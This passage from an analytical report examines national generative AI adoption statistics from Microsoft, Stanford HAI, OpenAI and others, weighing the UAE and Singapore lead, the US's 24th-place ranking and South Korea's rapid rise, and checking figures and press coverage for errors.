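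Anthropic's AI Usage Index divides a country's share of all Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population, so a country with 1% of that population and 2% of the use scores 2. Stanford HAI defines the measure in a footnote but uses Anthropic's data only for tasks and ways of working, so the AI Index does not compare Claude use with income. The World Bank's result for Claude is the closest substitute, and it points in the same direction as the others.

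Newer data from OpenAI give a more hopeful picture. *From asking to doing* (OpenAI, 2026) ranks 144 countries by ChatGPT messages per person and reports that countries with low use are gradually catching up. Between the first and second quarters of 2026, use grew fastest in parts of Latin America, Africa and Oceania. The data exclude accounts managed by organizations.

OpenAI reports changes in countries' ranks, which don't show how much AI use rises with income. A country can overtake its neighbors and still fall further behind the leaders in messages per person. The countries that rose most were Peru, Uruguay and Costa Rica, none of which is among the world's poorest. The findings are evidence that the order is changing, but not that AI use is no longer linked to income.

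*How people are using GenAI chatbots*, an OECD study of web traffic in mostly richer countries, estimates that the share of people visiting ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini rose from 18% to 28% on average between January 2025 and January 2026. It doesn't relate the figures to national income. Its estimate for Singapore, 63% of the population, is close to Microsoft's, so two different methods give similar results for at least one of the countries far above the trend.

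Surveys also compare people within countries. According to ITIF (2026), an American technology policy institute, OECD surveys found that 36.8% of people in member countries used generative AI in 2025. The OECD (2026) puts the difference between people with high and low incomes at about 21 percentage points, the same as the difference by education. Most OECD countries have good internet access, so something other than lack of access must explain much of the income difference. The difference by age is larger, at 53.6 points. These surveys can't show how AI use differs between rich and very poor countries, because the OECD has no very poor members.

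### The gap between North and South

Microsoft reports that the Global North's lead over the Global South in AI use is growing. The table shows AI use in both through mid-2026. The gap is the North's share minus the South's, and the ratio is the North's share divided by the South's.

| Period | North | South | Gap, percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
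| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

In mid-2026, the North had 12.6 more AI users per 100 working-age people than the South, up from 9.8 a year earlier. But the ratio between the two rates barely changed, and a working-age person in the North was about 1.8 times as likely to use AI as one in the South.

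In the second half of 2025, AI adoption grew by about 8% in both the North and the South. Microsoft wrote that it grew nearly twice as fast in the North, which is true in percentage points (1.8 against 1.0) because the North started from a higher level. In the first quarter of 2026, adoption grew by 11% in the North and 9% in the South. In the second quarter, both grew by about 5%, which fits OpenAI's finding that some countries with low use are catching up.

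The gap better measures how many people are missing out on any benefits of AI, while the ratio is better for judging whether the South is on a slower path. The ratio can't stay steady indefinitely, because the North's growth must slow as its share approaches 100%. The gap will then narrow if the South keeps growing, as happened with older technologies such as electricity.

The averages imply that about a fifth of the world's working-age population lives in the North and the rest in the South. The South therefore has roughly two thirds of all AI users, despite its lower rate of use.

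The second-quarter figures come from press accounts of Microsoft's September 2026 report, the latest in the series. RYT9 gives 28.8% for the North. A Chinese news item, 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), gives the same figure for the North and 16.2% for the South. The item seems to contain one outdated number, since it gives the United Arab Emirates 70.1%, the first-quarter value, where RYT9 has 73.3%. The 16.2% is still plausible, because combining it with the North's figure in the usual proportions produces a world average close to the reported 18.8%.

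The earlier World Bank data show a less even trend. Between April 2024 and April 2025, the ratio of ChatGPT use in high-income countries to use in lower-middle-income countries rose from 4.4 to 5.2, and the absolute gap also widened. The ratio of use in high-income countries to use in low-income countries fell from about 66 to 36, but low-income countries started from a tiny base. Their share of internet users on ChatGPT rose by only 0.4 percentage points, compared with seven in high-income countries.

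China strongly affects Microsoft's figures for the South because it has nearly a quarter of the South's working-age population. Microsoft's estimate for China omits Doubao, so it could be ten points too low. If so, the South's average is more than two points too low, and the gap with the North is too wide by the same amount.

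## The United Arab Emirates and Singapore: use far above what income predicts

The United Arab Emirates and Singapore have ranked first and second in all of Microsoft's estimates so far, and both have a much larger share of AI users than countries with similar incomes. Singapore's GDP per capita is close to Norway's, yet its AI User Share in the second half of 2025 was 14.5 percentage points higher. The Emirates' GDP per capita is not far above France's, but their share was 20 points higher.

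Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* covers the first half of 2025, when the two countries were almost level. The Emirates have since moved well ahead.

| Period | United Arab Emirates | Singapore | Emirates' lead, percentage points | World |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 59.4% | 58.6% | 0.8 | 15.1% |
| Second half of 2025 | 64.0% | 60.9% | 3.1 | 16.3% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 70.1% | 63.4% | 6.7 | 17.8% |
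| Second quarter of 2026 | 73.3% | 64.3% | 9.0 | 18.8% |

Over the whole period the Emirates gained 13.9 points and Singapore 5.7. Gains should get harder as fewer non-users remain, so the decline in non-users is also a useful comparison. Their share of working-age people fell from 40.6% to 26.7% in the Emirates, a drop of about a third, and from 41.4% to 35.7% in Singapore, a drop of about a seventh. Singapore's gain in the latest quarter, 0.9 points, was slightly smaller than the world's. South Korea gained a little more than the Emirates each time, but from a much lower level.

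### The 54% error and the latest figure

The April version of Stanford HAI's economy chapter gives the Emirates' adoption rate as 54% in both the highlights and the main text, but a chart on the next page and Microsoft's own table give 64%. The 54% can't be an older value, because the Emirates had already reached 59.4% in the first half of 2025. It is most likely a typo copied from one passage to the other. The complete report corrects it.

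Because the same sentence in the highlights gives Singapore 61%, the error in the April text makes Singapore appear to lead the world, with the Emirates second. It also makes the Emirates look less unusual, putting them about 8 percentage points above third-placed Norway when the real difference was nearly 18.

The Emirati dailies Al Bayan (*الإمارات تتصدر استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي التوليدي عالمياً بنسبة 73.3 %*, 2026) and Al-Ittihad (*مايكروسوفت*, 2026) give the same 73.3% for the second quarter of 2026 as RYT9. Al-Ittihad attributes the number to Microsoft's AI Economy Institute. The 70.1% in 凤凰网 matches Microsoft's first-quarter value.

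Other details in the coverage confirm 73.3%. Jassem (2026) reports in *UAE pulls ahead in global ranking on AI adoption*, an article in the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National, that the Emirates were "pulling further ahead" of Singapore. Singapore rose from 63.4% to 64.3% that quarter, so if the Emirates had stayed at 70.1%, their lead would have shrunk from 6.7 points to 5.8. A rise to 73.3% would be a gain of 3.2 points, which is consistent with RYT9's report that South Korea had the largest gain of any economy, at 3.5. The 70.1% figure is therefore for January to March 2026, and 73.3% is the latest.

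### Where the Emirates lead

The Emirates' first place in adoption often comes with broader claims about the country. Microsoft writes of its "global AI leadership" and praises its regulation and its efforts to attract talent. The Index's data support the claim about adoption, but the Emirates trail Singapore on the other measures in the table below, mostly by a wide margin.

| Indicator | United Arab Emirates | Singapore |
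|---|---|---|
| AI User Share, second half of 2025 | 64.0% (1st) | 60.9% (2nd) |
| Job postings that require AI skills, 2025 | 2.87% (7th of 22) | 4.69% (1st of 22) |
| AI authors and inventors per 100,000 people, 2025 | 28.4 | 109.5 |
| Private AI investment, 2025 | Outside the top 15 | $1.82 billion (11th) |
| Private AI investment, 2013 to 2025 | $4.24 billion (15th) | $9.09 billion (10th) |
| Newly funded AI companies, 2025 | Outside the top 15 | 49 (11th) |

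Singapore has far more AI talent than the Emirates. Zeki counts 28.4 AI authors and inventors per 100,000 people in the Emirates, or roughly 3,100 in a population of about 11 million. Singapore has more than twice as many, with little more than half the population. The Emirates' rate is also less than half that of the United States. Zeki misses engineers who apply AI inside a company without publishing anything. This omission could understate the talent in the Emirates, but it affects Singapore as well.

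The job posting figures measure what employers want, not who lives in a country. They come from Lightcast, a labor market data firm, and Stanford HAI plots them for 22 places, not including China, India, South Korea or Israel. In the share of postings that require AI skills, the Emirates are behind Singapore, Hong Kong, Luxembourg, Spain, Canada and Poland, and just ahead of Sweden and the United States. Demand for AI specialists has little to do with how many people use AI. The share is 0.99% in France and 0.81% in New Zealand, yet both countries are among the top seven in adoption.

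The Emirates matter more to AI as a source of capital than as a home for start-ups. Private investment totals are a poor guide to the Emirates' role in AI finance because they count money raised by companies in a country, so the Emirates' total leaves out what Emirati funds invest abroad. Stanford HAI names MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm, as one of the four companies that founded Stargate, a venture that plans to spend between $100 billion and $500 billion on data centers in the United States.

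Leadership in governance is harder to test because it has no agreed measure. The Emirates appointed the world's first minister of state for AI, Omar Sultan Al Olama, in October 2017, but being first is little evidence of how well their policies work. The only number Microsoft offers is a survey result on trust in AI, and people can trust AI without approving of how their government handles it.

The Emirates made AI a subject in government schools from kindergarten to grade 12, starting in the 2025–26 school year. Few other countries have gone that far. These classes can't explain the 2025 adoption figures, though, because they had barely begun and most of the pupils are under 15, the minimum age in Microsoft's figures. Courses outside school started earlier. Middle East AI News' *UAE extends global lead in AI adoption* mentions a national AI summer camp that has run for seven years.

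### How the Emirati press presented the results

Emirati coverage mostly gets the numbers right, but some headlines overstate what the numbers measure. In September, an Al Bayan headline accurately said that the Emirates lead the world in the use of generative AI. A week later, the newspaper shortened this to "the Emirates lead the world in AI" in the headline of *اﻹﻣﺎرات ﺗﺘﺼﺪر اﻟﻌﺎﻟﻢ ﻓﻲ اﻟﺬﻛﺎء اﻻﺻﻄﻨﺎﻋﻲ* (2026), although the article opens with the rate of use.

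The trade newsletter Middle East AI News made a different mistake with the first-quarter result. Its headline, *UAE leads the world in AI adoption with 70% workplace usage*, presents a share of the working-age population as workplace usage. The estimate also covers students and people without a job, and it counts use for any purpose. The article itself describes the figure correctly.

Several outlets emphasized which countries ranked below the Emirates. Emirates 24/7's *UAE leads global AI adoption, surpasses 70% usage rate* lists Singapore, Norway, Ireland and the United Kingdom as advanced economies that rank lower, and Al Bayan points to the wide margin over the United States. Gulf News' *UAE ranked world’s leading adopter of artificial intelligence in 2026* bases its claim about the year on first-quarter data. Al-Ittihad calls the 73.3% a record, but the Emirates' share has risen to a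 new high in every edition.

The business news site Zawya carried a press release that links the first-quarter result to "resilience, operational continuity, and responsible growth", none of which Microsoft's method measures. The Emirati trade publication Middle East AI News credits early government leadership and "regulatory pragmatism", a phrase from Microsoft's January report, so its agreement with Microsoft isn't independent support for the policy explanation.

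### Microsoft's explanation

In January 2026, Microsoft argued that the Emirates' high adoption resulted from a deliberate strategy. Five years before ChatGPT appeared, the government appointed an AI minister and adopted a national strategy for nine priority sectors. It then began to use AI in public services. By Microsoft's account, residents already knew and trusted the technology when chatbots arrived. The government also set up regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can test products under supervision, offered special visas to AI specialists, and issued general principles instead of detailed rules.

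Singapore followed a similar course, starting in 2014 with the Smart Nation program, which moved many public services online. The government founded AI Singapore, a national research and training program, in 2017 and published its first National AI Strategy in 2019. A second strategy followed in December 2023, with a target of 15,000 AI practitioners. Singapore adopted a national AI strategy two years after the Emirates and had no minister for AI in 2017, yet its adoption rate in early 2025 was only 0.8 points lower. High adoption evidently does not require appointing an AI minister early. Long investment in digital government, which both countries have made, may matter more.

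An early AI strategy isn't sufficient either. Canada announced one in March 2017, seven months before the Emirates, and its adoption rate in the second half of 2025 was 35.0%. Finland began a national AI program in 2017, and in 2018 the University of Helsinki opened a free online course that aimed to teach 1% of Finns the basics of AI. Finland's adoption rate was 27.3%, below that of the United States. Canada's strategy was mostly about research. Microsoft's account could therefore still hold if what counts is the use of AI in public services, but Microsoft gives no measure of that for any country.

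Policies from 2017 might explain why the Emirates had a high rate in early 2025, when Singapore's was nearly the same, but they can't easily explain why the Emirates then gained more than twice as many points as Singapore within about a year. Something more recent must have contributed, or the effect of the older policies must have grown just as Singapore's slowed.

Microsoft's argument from familiarity also depends on people having lived in the Emirates while they became familiar with AI. Many of today's residents moved there after 2017, and some after ChatGPT came out. They brought their AI habits and their opinions about AI with them.

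The visas could have only a small direct effect on adoption. The roughly 3,100 AI authors and inventors Zeki counts are about 0.03% of the population, while each percentage point of AI User Share equals about 90,000 people. Specialists may still raise adoption indirectly, by building services that others use or persuading employers to buy AI tools.

### Trust in AI

The trust figures come from the 2025 Trust Barometer, a yearly survey by the American public relations firm Edelman. According to Microsoft, about 67% of people in the Emirates trust AI, compared with 32% in the United States. This 35-point gap is almost as large as the 35.7-point gap between the two countries' adoption rates in the second half of 2025, which makes trust look like a powerful explanation.

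Microsoft's comparison with Europe weakens the case that trust explains high adoption. The company says Western European countries average the same level of trust as the United States. But Ireland, France and Spain all had adoption rates above 40% in the second half of 2025, and Norway's was higher still, while the United States had 28.3%. Trust can't explain this difference of 13 points or more unless it varies within Western Europe. It might be higher in Ireland or France than in Germany, whose adoption rate is close to the American one. Testing that would require trust figures for each country.

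The direction of the effect is also uncertain. People who trust AI are more willing to try it, but people who use a chatbot every day and find it helpful may come to trust it. Chatbots had been available for about two years when Edelman did the survey, long enough for use to shape opinion. Trust probably contributes to adoption in the Emirates, but high use could also partly explain the 67% trust figure.

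Microsoft isn't a neutral judge of Emirati policy. In 2024 it invested $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, and its president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. This is a reason to question Microsoft's explanation more than the numbers, because Microsoft chose which policies to praise, while every country's estimate comes from the same formula.

### Population and jobs

The Emirates and Singapore are more like large cities than like most countries. Singapore is a city, and most people in the Emirates live in or near Dubai, Abu Dhabi and Sharjah. National averages elsewhere include small towns and rural areas, where internet connections are often worse and fewer people work in offices. Comparing the two with London or Seoul would be fairer than comparing them with the United Kingdom or South Korea.

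Nearly nine in ten residents of the Emirates are foreign nationals, and most of them came for a job or with a family member who had one. Few people retire there, so the population aged 15 to 64 includes many employed people in their twenties, thirties and forties. In the OECD's surveys, younger adults use AI much more than older ones. Singapore also depends on foreign labor, but less heavily, with about three in ten people there being neither citizens nor permanent residents.

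A large foreign workforce could raise or lower adoption, depending on the jobs those workers do. Many foreign workers in both countries are builders, cleaners, drivers or domestic workers, who have less use for AI at work and may own a phone but no computer.

A small, urban, largely foreign population is not enough by itself to produce an adoption rate like that of the Emirates. Kuwait and Qatar are also small, urban and dependent on foreign workers, and foreigners make up about two thirds of Kuwait's population and nearly nine tenths of Qatar's. Yet in the first half of 2025, adoption was 59.4% in the Emirates, 35.7% in Qatar and 17.7% in Kuwait. Income can't explain Qatar's lower rate, because Qatar is richer per person than the Emirates.

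The mix of industries may be a better explanation. Dubai and Singapore are regional centers for finance, trade, media and professional services, while oil and gas dominate the economies of Qatar and Kuwait. Computer and mathematical tasks account for close to 40% of Claude use, according to Anthropic data that Stanford HAI reproduces. In the United States, the information sector, professional services and finance have the highest shares of job postings that require AI skills. A country with many people in such jobs would have more AI users than others with the same income. This explanation fits the United Arab Emirates and Singapore, but nobody has tested it with their occupational data.

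English probably helps as well. It is a common working language in the Emirates and an official language in Singapore, and the World Bank found more chatbot use where more people speak English well. But English can't explain the whole lead, because the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand were all between 36% and 41% in the second half of 2025.

Policy can also be part of these explanations. Both governments chose to attract foreign companies and skilled workers, which partly explains the populations and industries their countries have now. But that was economic policy, much of it decades old, and it would have raised the use of almost any office technology. Microsoft credits AI policy in particular.

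### How much of the lead is measurement

Parts of the excess may come from the method itself. The device factor described by Misra and colleagues depends on the number of computers per person, which doesn't show how evenly people own them. Take an imaginary country where 60 of every 100 working-age people have a computer. Many have two, so there are enough machines for a device factor of 1. Half of the computer users use AI, and phones and computers generate equal web traffic. The method gives this country an AI User Share of 75%:

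50% + 50% − (50% × 50%) = 75%

Now suppose that only a quarter of the 40 people without a computer use AI, on their phones, which adds 10 users. If the 75% estimate is right for the 60 computer owners, they add 45, so the true share is 55%, 20 points below the estimate. The Emirates and Singapore both have well-equipped office workers alongside large numbers of manual workers, so such an error is plausible in both, although its size is unknown.

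Overlap between devices also matters more at high rates. With a device factor of 1 and equal traffic, complete overlap would reduce the latest estimates to about 48% for the Emirates and 40% for Singapore.

Virtual private networks could particularly inflate Singapore's figure, because people in China, where OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their chatbots, may connect through servers in Singapore. The country is so small that even a modest number of these users would affect the estimate. If 36% of computer users actually in Singapore use AI, but one in ten of the computers that appear to be there belongs to a foreign AI user, the observed share would be 42.4%. With a device factor of 1 and equal traffic, the final estimate would rise from 59% to about 67%.

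The OECD's similar estimate for Singapore comes from web traffic, which can have the same problem with foreign visitors.

The measurement method is unlikely to explain the whole lead over other rich countries. Qatar has a similarly divided workforce and its estimate comes from the same formula, yet that estimate was 41.8% for the first quarter of 2026, 28 points below the Emirates'. The exact percentages for the Emirates and Singapore are therefore less reliable than their places at the top of the ranking.

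## The United States: first in building AI, 24th in using it

U.S. companies build more leading AI models and raise more money than those of any other country, yet the country's AI User Share in the second half of 2025 was 28.3%, less than half that of either the Emirates or Singapore. The table shows the U.S. lead on the supply side, using Stanford HAI figures for 2025.

| Measure | United States | Next highest |
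|---|---|---|
| Notable AI models | 50 | China, 30 |
| Private AI investment | $285.9 billion | China, $12.4 billion |
| Newly funded AI companies | 1,953 | United Kingdom, 172 |
| Data centers | 5,427 | Germany, 529 |

### Models, money and data centers

A few companies produce most of the American models. OpenAI released 19 of the year's notable models, Google 12, Anthropic 7 and Elon Musk's xAI 5. California companies received $218 billion in investment, about three quarters of the national total, while more than half of the states received less than $100 million each, according to Stanford HAI. OpenAI's $40 billion funding round in March 2025 equals about 14% of the year's American investment.

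The United States still leads in investment after adjusting for population, with roughly $840 per inhabitant, more than twice the figure for Israel. But its lead in data centers disappears after the same adjustment, because the United States and the Netherlands both have about 16 or 17 per million people.

The data center count is also a weak measure of AI capacity. Stanford HAI's highlights describe the 5,427 facilities as AI data centers, but the chart appears to count data centers of every kind. HAI cautions that the count doesn't account for size, computing capacity or how heavily each site is used. The count places the United Kingdom ahead of China, though few people would say the United Kingdom has more computing power.

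A large AI industry gives little reason to expect unusually high use at home, because its customers are all over the world. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who used to run the Allen Institute for AI, points out in the technology news site GeekWire that Americans can use the same tools as everyone else, on the same day and usually for free. Poor access therefore can't explain low American use, but living near the tools' makers is no advantage either.

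### Researchers moving to the United States

The United States has about 42% of the AI authors and inventors in the 21 countries for which Stanford HAI gives Zeki's figures. HAI reports that the number moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year. Lynch and GeekWire call these people "AI scholars", although Zeki's data also include developers.

The only mobility data in HAI's research chapter are net flows, the number of people arriving minus the number leaving. HAI also uses the net flow chart to illustrate the claim on its website. Net flow can fall even if the number of arrivals doesn't. If 1,000 people arrive and 700 leave, the net flow is 300. If departures then rise to 970 while arrivals stay the same, the net flow falls by 90%, to 30.

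The American net flow peaked at 324.6 in 2022 and was 26.0 in 2025. HAI labels these values as 12-month averages. They appear to be people per month, which would mean the country gained about 3,900 people in a year at the peak and about 310 in 2025. HAI does not give the 2017 value, but if the 89% drop refers to net flow, it was about 236. In that case, net flow was higher in 2022 than in 2017, and the whole decline came after 2022.

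Zeki's data leave out China, probably one of the largest sources of AI researchers who move to the United States. They also seem to cover only moves among the 21 countries in Stanford HAI's chart, since those countries' net flows for 2025 add up to a gain of only about four people. If so, a researcher arriving from Iran or Vietnam would not be counted.

The latest drop could also be partly due to a delay in the data, because someone who moved in late 2025 may not have published from the new address yet. The fall from 324.6 to 26.0 is probably too large for this delay to explain fully. But the 89% figure covers American gains from a limited group of countries, so it doesn't measure total immigration of AI researchers.

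### What 24th place means

The United States ranks 24th of the 147 economies in Microsoft's ranking, which puts it in the top sixth, but descriptions of the ranking often make its position sound worse. Etzioni writes that the Index measures adoption in two dozen economies, which would make 24th the last place. Stanford HAI places the United States "in the lower half of the global adoption ranking", which is true only of the 30 economies on HAI's chart. The United States also has about 62 million AI users, compared with fewer than 6 million in the Emirates.

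The exact rank means little because many countries have similar rates. Hungary, in 19th place, is only 3.3 percentage points ahead of Costa Rica, in 30th. Denmark, Germany, Poland, Taiwan and the United States, in places 20 to 24, are within 0.4 points of one another. The United States would have ranked 20th with a rate half a point higher, and 26th with a rate 0.6 points lower. Microsoft publishes no margins of error, but its assumptions about phones alone could shift an estimate by more than these amounts.

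American adoption rose by two points during 2025, but the United States fell from 23rd place to 24th because one country, South Korea, overtook it. The distance from the leaders is more meaningful than this one-place drop. Qatar, in tenth place, was ten points ahead, a gap that small errors can't explain.

The United States has since moved up slightly. The figures for 2026 come from Microsoft's first-quarter report and, for the second quarter, from 凤凰网.

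| Period | United States | Rank | World | US rate ÷ world rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 26.3% | 23 | 15.1% | 1.74 |
| Second half of 2025 | 28.3% | 24 | 16.3% | 1.74 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 31.3% | 21 | 17.8% | 1.76 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 33.0% | 21 | 18.8% | 1.76 |

In the first quarter of 2026, the United States passed Denmark, Germany and Poland, each by no more than 0.3 points. In the second quarter, US adoption rose by 1.7 points, compared with 1.0 for the world and 0.9 for Singapore. MediaPost wrote in its headline on that quarter that the United States "stalls", which is true only of its rank.

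American adoption has stayed at about 1.75 times the world average throughout the period, so it has grown at almost the same rate as the average. Earlier, it grew more slowly than adoption worldwide. Microsoft found growth of 25% in the United States and 35% worldwide between October 2024 and the end of 2025.

### The gap below the income trend

The United States looks weaker when compared with countries of similar income. Etzioni estimates that it is about 13 percentage points below the trend line in the Index's chart of adoption against GDP per capita. Matching the trend would put US adoption at about 41% and add nearly 30 million users.

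The 13-point figure is approximate. Few countries are as rich as the United States, so the height of the line at that income depends on a handful of countries. One is Singapore, whose very high estimate may be inflated and would pull the line up. In the second half of 2025, Norway was 18 points above the United States, but Switzerland was only 6.5 points above it and Denmark was almost level.

Etzioni also calls the American gap the largest of any wealthy country. This claim is less certain, because Japan's adoption rate was only about 19% at the time, 23 points below that of Spain, which has nearly the same income.

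#### Public mistrust

Etzioni suggests three reasons for the gap, drawing on other findings in the Index. The first, that American workers expect AI to make their jobs worse, is based on the finding that only 33% of Americans expect AI to make their jobs better. The other 67% presumably include people who expect no change or don't know, so the figure doesn't show that most workers are pessimistic.

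His second reason is distrust of government. Only 31% of Americans trust their government to regulate AI, the lowest share in any country surveyed. But that distrust might reduce support for AI in public life without reducing private use. Someone can doubt that Congress will write good AI laws and still use ChatGPT to draft an email.

Stanford HAI also links low American adoption to a "more cautious public mood", but does not test the connection. Caution may well reduce use, but several Western European countries have much higher adoption than the United States despite the region's similarly low trust in AI.

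#### American companies

Etzioni's third reason is that American firms are adopting AI more slowly than firms in China or Europe. The McKinsey survey in the Index supports this only for the latest increase. In 2025, the share of respondents whose organizations use AI rose by 8 percentage points in North America, 11 in Europe and 13 in Greater China. North America started from the highest level, 82%.

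By the end of the survey period, the share of organizations using AI was 90% in North America, 91% in Europe and 88% in Greater China. These differences are too small to explain why the United States is so far behind France or Ireland in personal use. But the survey doesn't measure how many employees in each organization use AI, which could still differ by region.

#### Cities, rural areas and colleges

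Microsoft attributes the low national rank partly to uneven adoption across the country. *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven* introduces the company's first estimates for states and counties. In early 2026, adoption averaged 32.9% in metropolitan counties, 21.7% in counties around smaller towns and 16.2% in rural ones.

Lower use in rural areas can explain only a small part of the low US rank. If the whole country had the metropolitan rate, the United States would have ranked 19th instead of 21st in that quarter. Other countries have rural areas too, and excluding them would raise those countries' rates as well.

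Route Fifty's *Report shows steady, yet uneven, AI adoption across US* (2026) ranks Maryland first in AI adoption at 36.3%, followed by Utah, Texas, Virginia and New Jersey. Maryland would rank only 17th as a country. California receives most of the investment but is not among the top five, so within the United States, as in the world, the places that build the most AI do not necessarily use it most.

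Colleges make a clearer difference. Among counties with at least 10,000 residents, the 15 with the highest adoption all have a college or university, Route Fifty reports. Microsoft reports average adoption of 28.6% in counties with a high share of people aged 18 to 24 and 20.3% in the rest. Both averages are below the national rate of 31.3%, so Microsoft must have weighted every county equally, regardless of population. The comparison describes typical counties, many of them small, rather than the places where most Americans live. It also doesn't explain the gap with other rich countries, which have students too.

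None of these explanations accounts for much of the 13-point gap. Some of the gap may not be real, because a large American survey finds far more AI users than Microsoft does.

### The survey behind the 53%

One of the AI Index's best-known findings is that generative AI reached 53% adoption within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. The number comes from an online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64. Alexander Bick, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, runs the survey with his colleagues, and a project at Harvard publishes the results.

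Stanford HAI doesn't make clear that the 53% comes from a survey of Americans. The chapter overview calls the figure "population-level adoption" without naming a population, and the highlights put it right before a sentence about differences between countries. A footnote gives the survey's initials and the respondents' ages, but not their country.

Many outlets mistook the 53% figure for a global one. SmarterX, an AI education company, reported "53% global population adoption", and Tech Newsday's *AI progress accelerates globally as capability, adoption and risk expand in parallel* (2026) put AI use at over half of the global population. That would be more than 4 billion people. Microsoft's global figure of 16.3% for the second half of 2025 implies about 860 million users aged 15 to 64.

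The comparison with older technologies also uses American data, and it favors AI. Adopting the personal computer in the early 1980s meant buying an expensive machine, while people can open a chatbot for free on a phone or computer they already own.

#### Why 53% and 28.3% can both describe the United States

The table compares the survey with Microsoft's two estimates.

| | American survey | Microsoft, United States | Microsoft, world |
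|---|---|---|---|
| Share who use generative AI | 53% | 28.3% | 16.3% |
| Period | 2025 | Second half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 |
| Ages | 18–64 | 15–64 | 15–64 |
| Sign of use | Respondent's own answer | Visit to one of 19 tools | Visit to one of 19 tools |
| Devices | Any | Windows computers, scaled up to cover others | Windows computers, scaled up to cover others |

Age explains almost none of the difference. Americans aged 15 to 17 are about 6% of the 15–64 age group, so even if none of them used AI, adding them would lower the survey result only to about 50%. They probably use it more than adults do, since four in five high school and college students use AI for schoolwork, according to Index figures reproduced by GeekWire.

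The threshold for use doesn't explain it either. Bick and his colleagues ask people whether they use generative AI for their job and whether they use it outside work, and count anyone who says yes to either as a user. Microsoft's threshold is also low, if one visit in six months counts. Someone who tried a chatbot once in July might even answer no in the survey and still count as a user in Microsoft's telemetry.

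The survey's question matters more, because respondents can count any product that generates text or images, including an assistant inside a word processor or the AI summaries in a search engine, while Microsoft counts only the tools on its list. People may also misremember or exaggerate their use, and those who answer online surveys may be more comfortable with new technology than other Americans. All of these would make the survey result higher than Microsoft's.

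The other main reason is probably the difference in device coverage. The survey covers iPhones, Macs and phone apps, which are common in the United States, while Microsoft accounts for them by adjusting its Windows data.

In a simplified calculation with a device factor of 1 and equal web traffic from phones and computers, Microsoft's 28.3% corresponds to about 15% of people using AI on a computer and another 15% on a phone, with some overlap. If that computer figure and the survey's 53% are both right, about 45% of people must use AI on a phone, three times as many as Microsoft's adjustment assumes. Phone apps, which web traffic doesn't capture, could account for some of the difference, but probably not all of it. More likely, Microsoft's estimate is too low and the survey's is somewhat too high.

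#### What the survey means for the ranking

The survey can't be used to correct the United States' rank, because the researchers haven't asked people in other countries the same questions. If Microsoft misses as many users in France and Ireland, the American rank could be right even though the percentage is far too low. If it misses more in the United States, because Americans own more Macs or rely more on phone apps, the rank is also too low.

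Other surveys give some reason to doubt that the United States lags behind its peers in using AI. The average in the OECD's surveys for 2025 was 36.8%, well below the American figure of 53%. The comparison is rough because the questions and age groups differ.

The survey and the world estimate are even less comparable, because they differ in both method and population. Microsoft's figures, which all use the same method, show American adoption at 1.7 times the world average. If Microsoft underestimated use everywhere by the same proportion as the survey suggests for the United States, the world figure for late 2025 would be about 31%, still far below 53%.

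The American survey result has risen since. In a section on AI's value to its users, Stanford HAI reports an increase from 48% of "U.S. adults" in 2025 to 56% in early 2026. It also puts the number of users in 2026 at 115 million, which is 56% of about 205 million people. That is roughly the number of Americans aged 18 to 64, but the country has more than 260 million adults. The 56% therefore leaves out people aged 65 and over, and the share of all American adults who use AI is probably lower.

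## South Korea: the largest rise in the ranking

In the first half of 2025, South Korea ranked two places below the United States in AI use, with almost the same share of users. A year later, it ranked nine places above the United States. It gained more percentage points than any other economy in each of Microsoft's three updates. South Korea's latest share is 40.6%, according to *S. Korea ranks 12th in global AI adoption* (Nam, 2026), a short article in The Korea Herald, and *MS “韓 생성형 AI 사용률 40% 첫 돌파…세계 12위로 상승”* (조, 2026), from the Korean technology daily 전자신문.

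| Period | South Korea | Rank | Gain, percentage points | World |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 25.9% | 25 | – | 15.1% |
| Second half of 2025 | 30.7% | 18 | 4.8 | 16.3% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 37.1% | 16 | 6.4 | 17.8% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 40.6% | 12 | 3.5 | 18.8% |

The ranks are a poor guide to how fast use grew. In the second half of 2025, South Korea gained 4.8 points and rose seven places, because seven countries were no more than two points ahead. Use grew fastest in early 2026, when a larger gain in a single quarter moved the country past only Austria and Sweden. Nam and 조 both report the largest increase for three quarters in a row, but the first of those gains took half a year.

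Income can't explain the change. South Korea's GDP per capita is close to Spain's and Japan's, but in early 2025 its adoption rate was about 14 points below Spain's and 9 points above Japan's. By mid-2026 the gap with Spain had narrowed to less than five points, although incomes had barely changed.

The rise also began before 2025. Microsoft reports that AI use in South Korea grew by more than 80% between October 2024 and the end of 2025. A chart in the web version of the report puts the figure at 81.4% but labels it as growth from the first half of 2025 to the second. That label must be wrong, because the AI User Share rose from 25.9% to 30.7% over that period, an increase of only 19%. If the 81.4% refers to the AI User Share, about 17% of working-age South Koreans used AI in October 2024, and about 9 of the 14 percentage points gained by late 2025 were already included in the figure for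 the first half of the year.

### Korean surveys

Surveys in South Korea show higher AI use than Microsoft's figures do, as the American survey does for the United States. The Ministry of Science and ICT found that 33.3% of people had used generative AI in 2024, up from 17.6% in 2023. A Bank of Korea survey of workers in mid-2025 found that 63.5% had used it, and 51.8% had used it for their jobs.

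The survey questions differ from Microsoft's measure. Someone who tried a chatbot once in 2023 could count as a user in the ministry's survey, and workers probably use AI more than retired people or homemakers. Still, the surveys support Microsoft's findings that AI use in South Korea is high and was growing fast by 2024. Neither survey covers the period after mid-2025, when the country climbed the ranking, so they can't confirm the 15-point gain.

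South Korea also has more paying ChatGPT subscribers than any country except the United States, according to OpenAI figures that Microsoft cites. It is ahead of several richer or larger countries, including Japan, Germany and India.

### Government measures

In January 2026, Microsoft attributed the rise to government policy, better Korean in the leading AI models, and a trend for AI-generated images.

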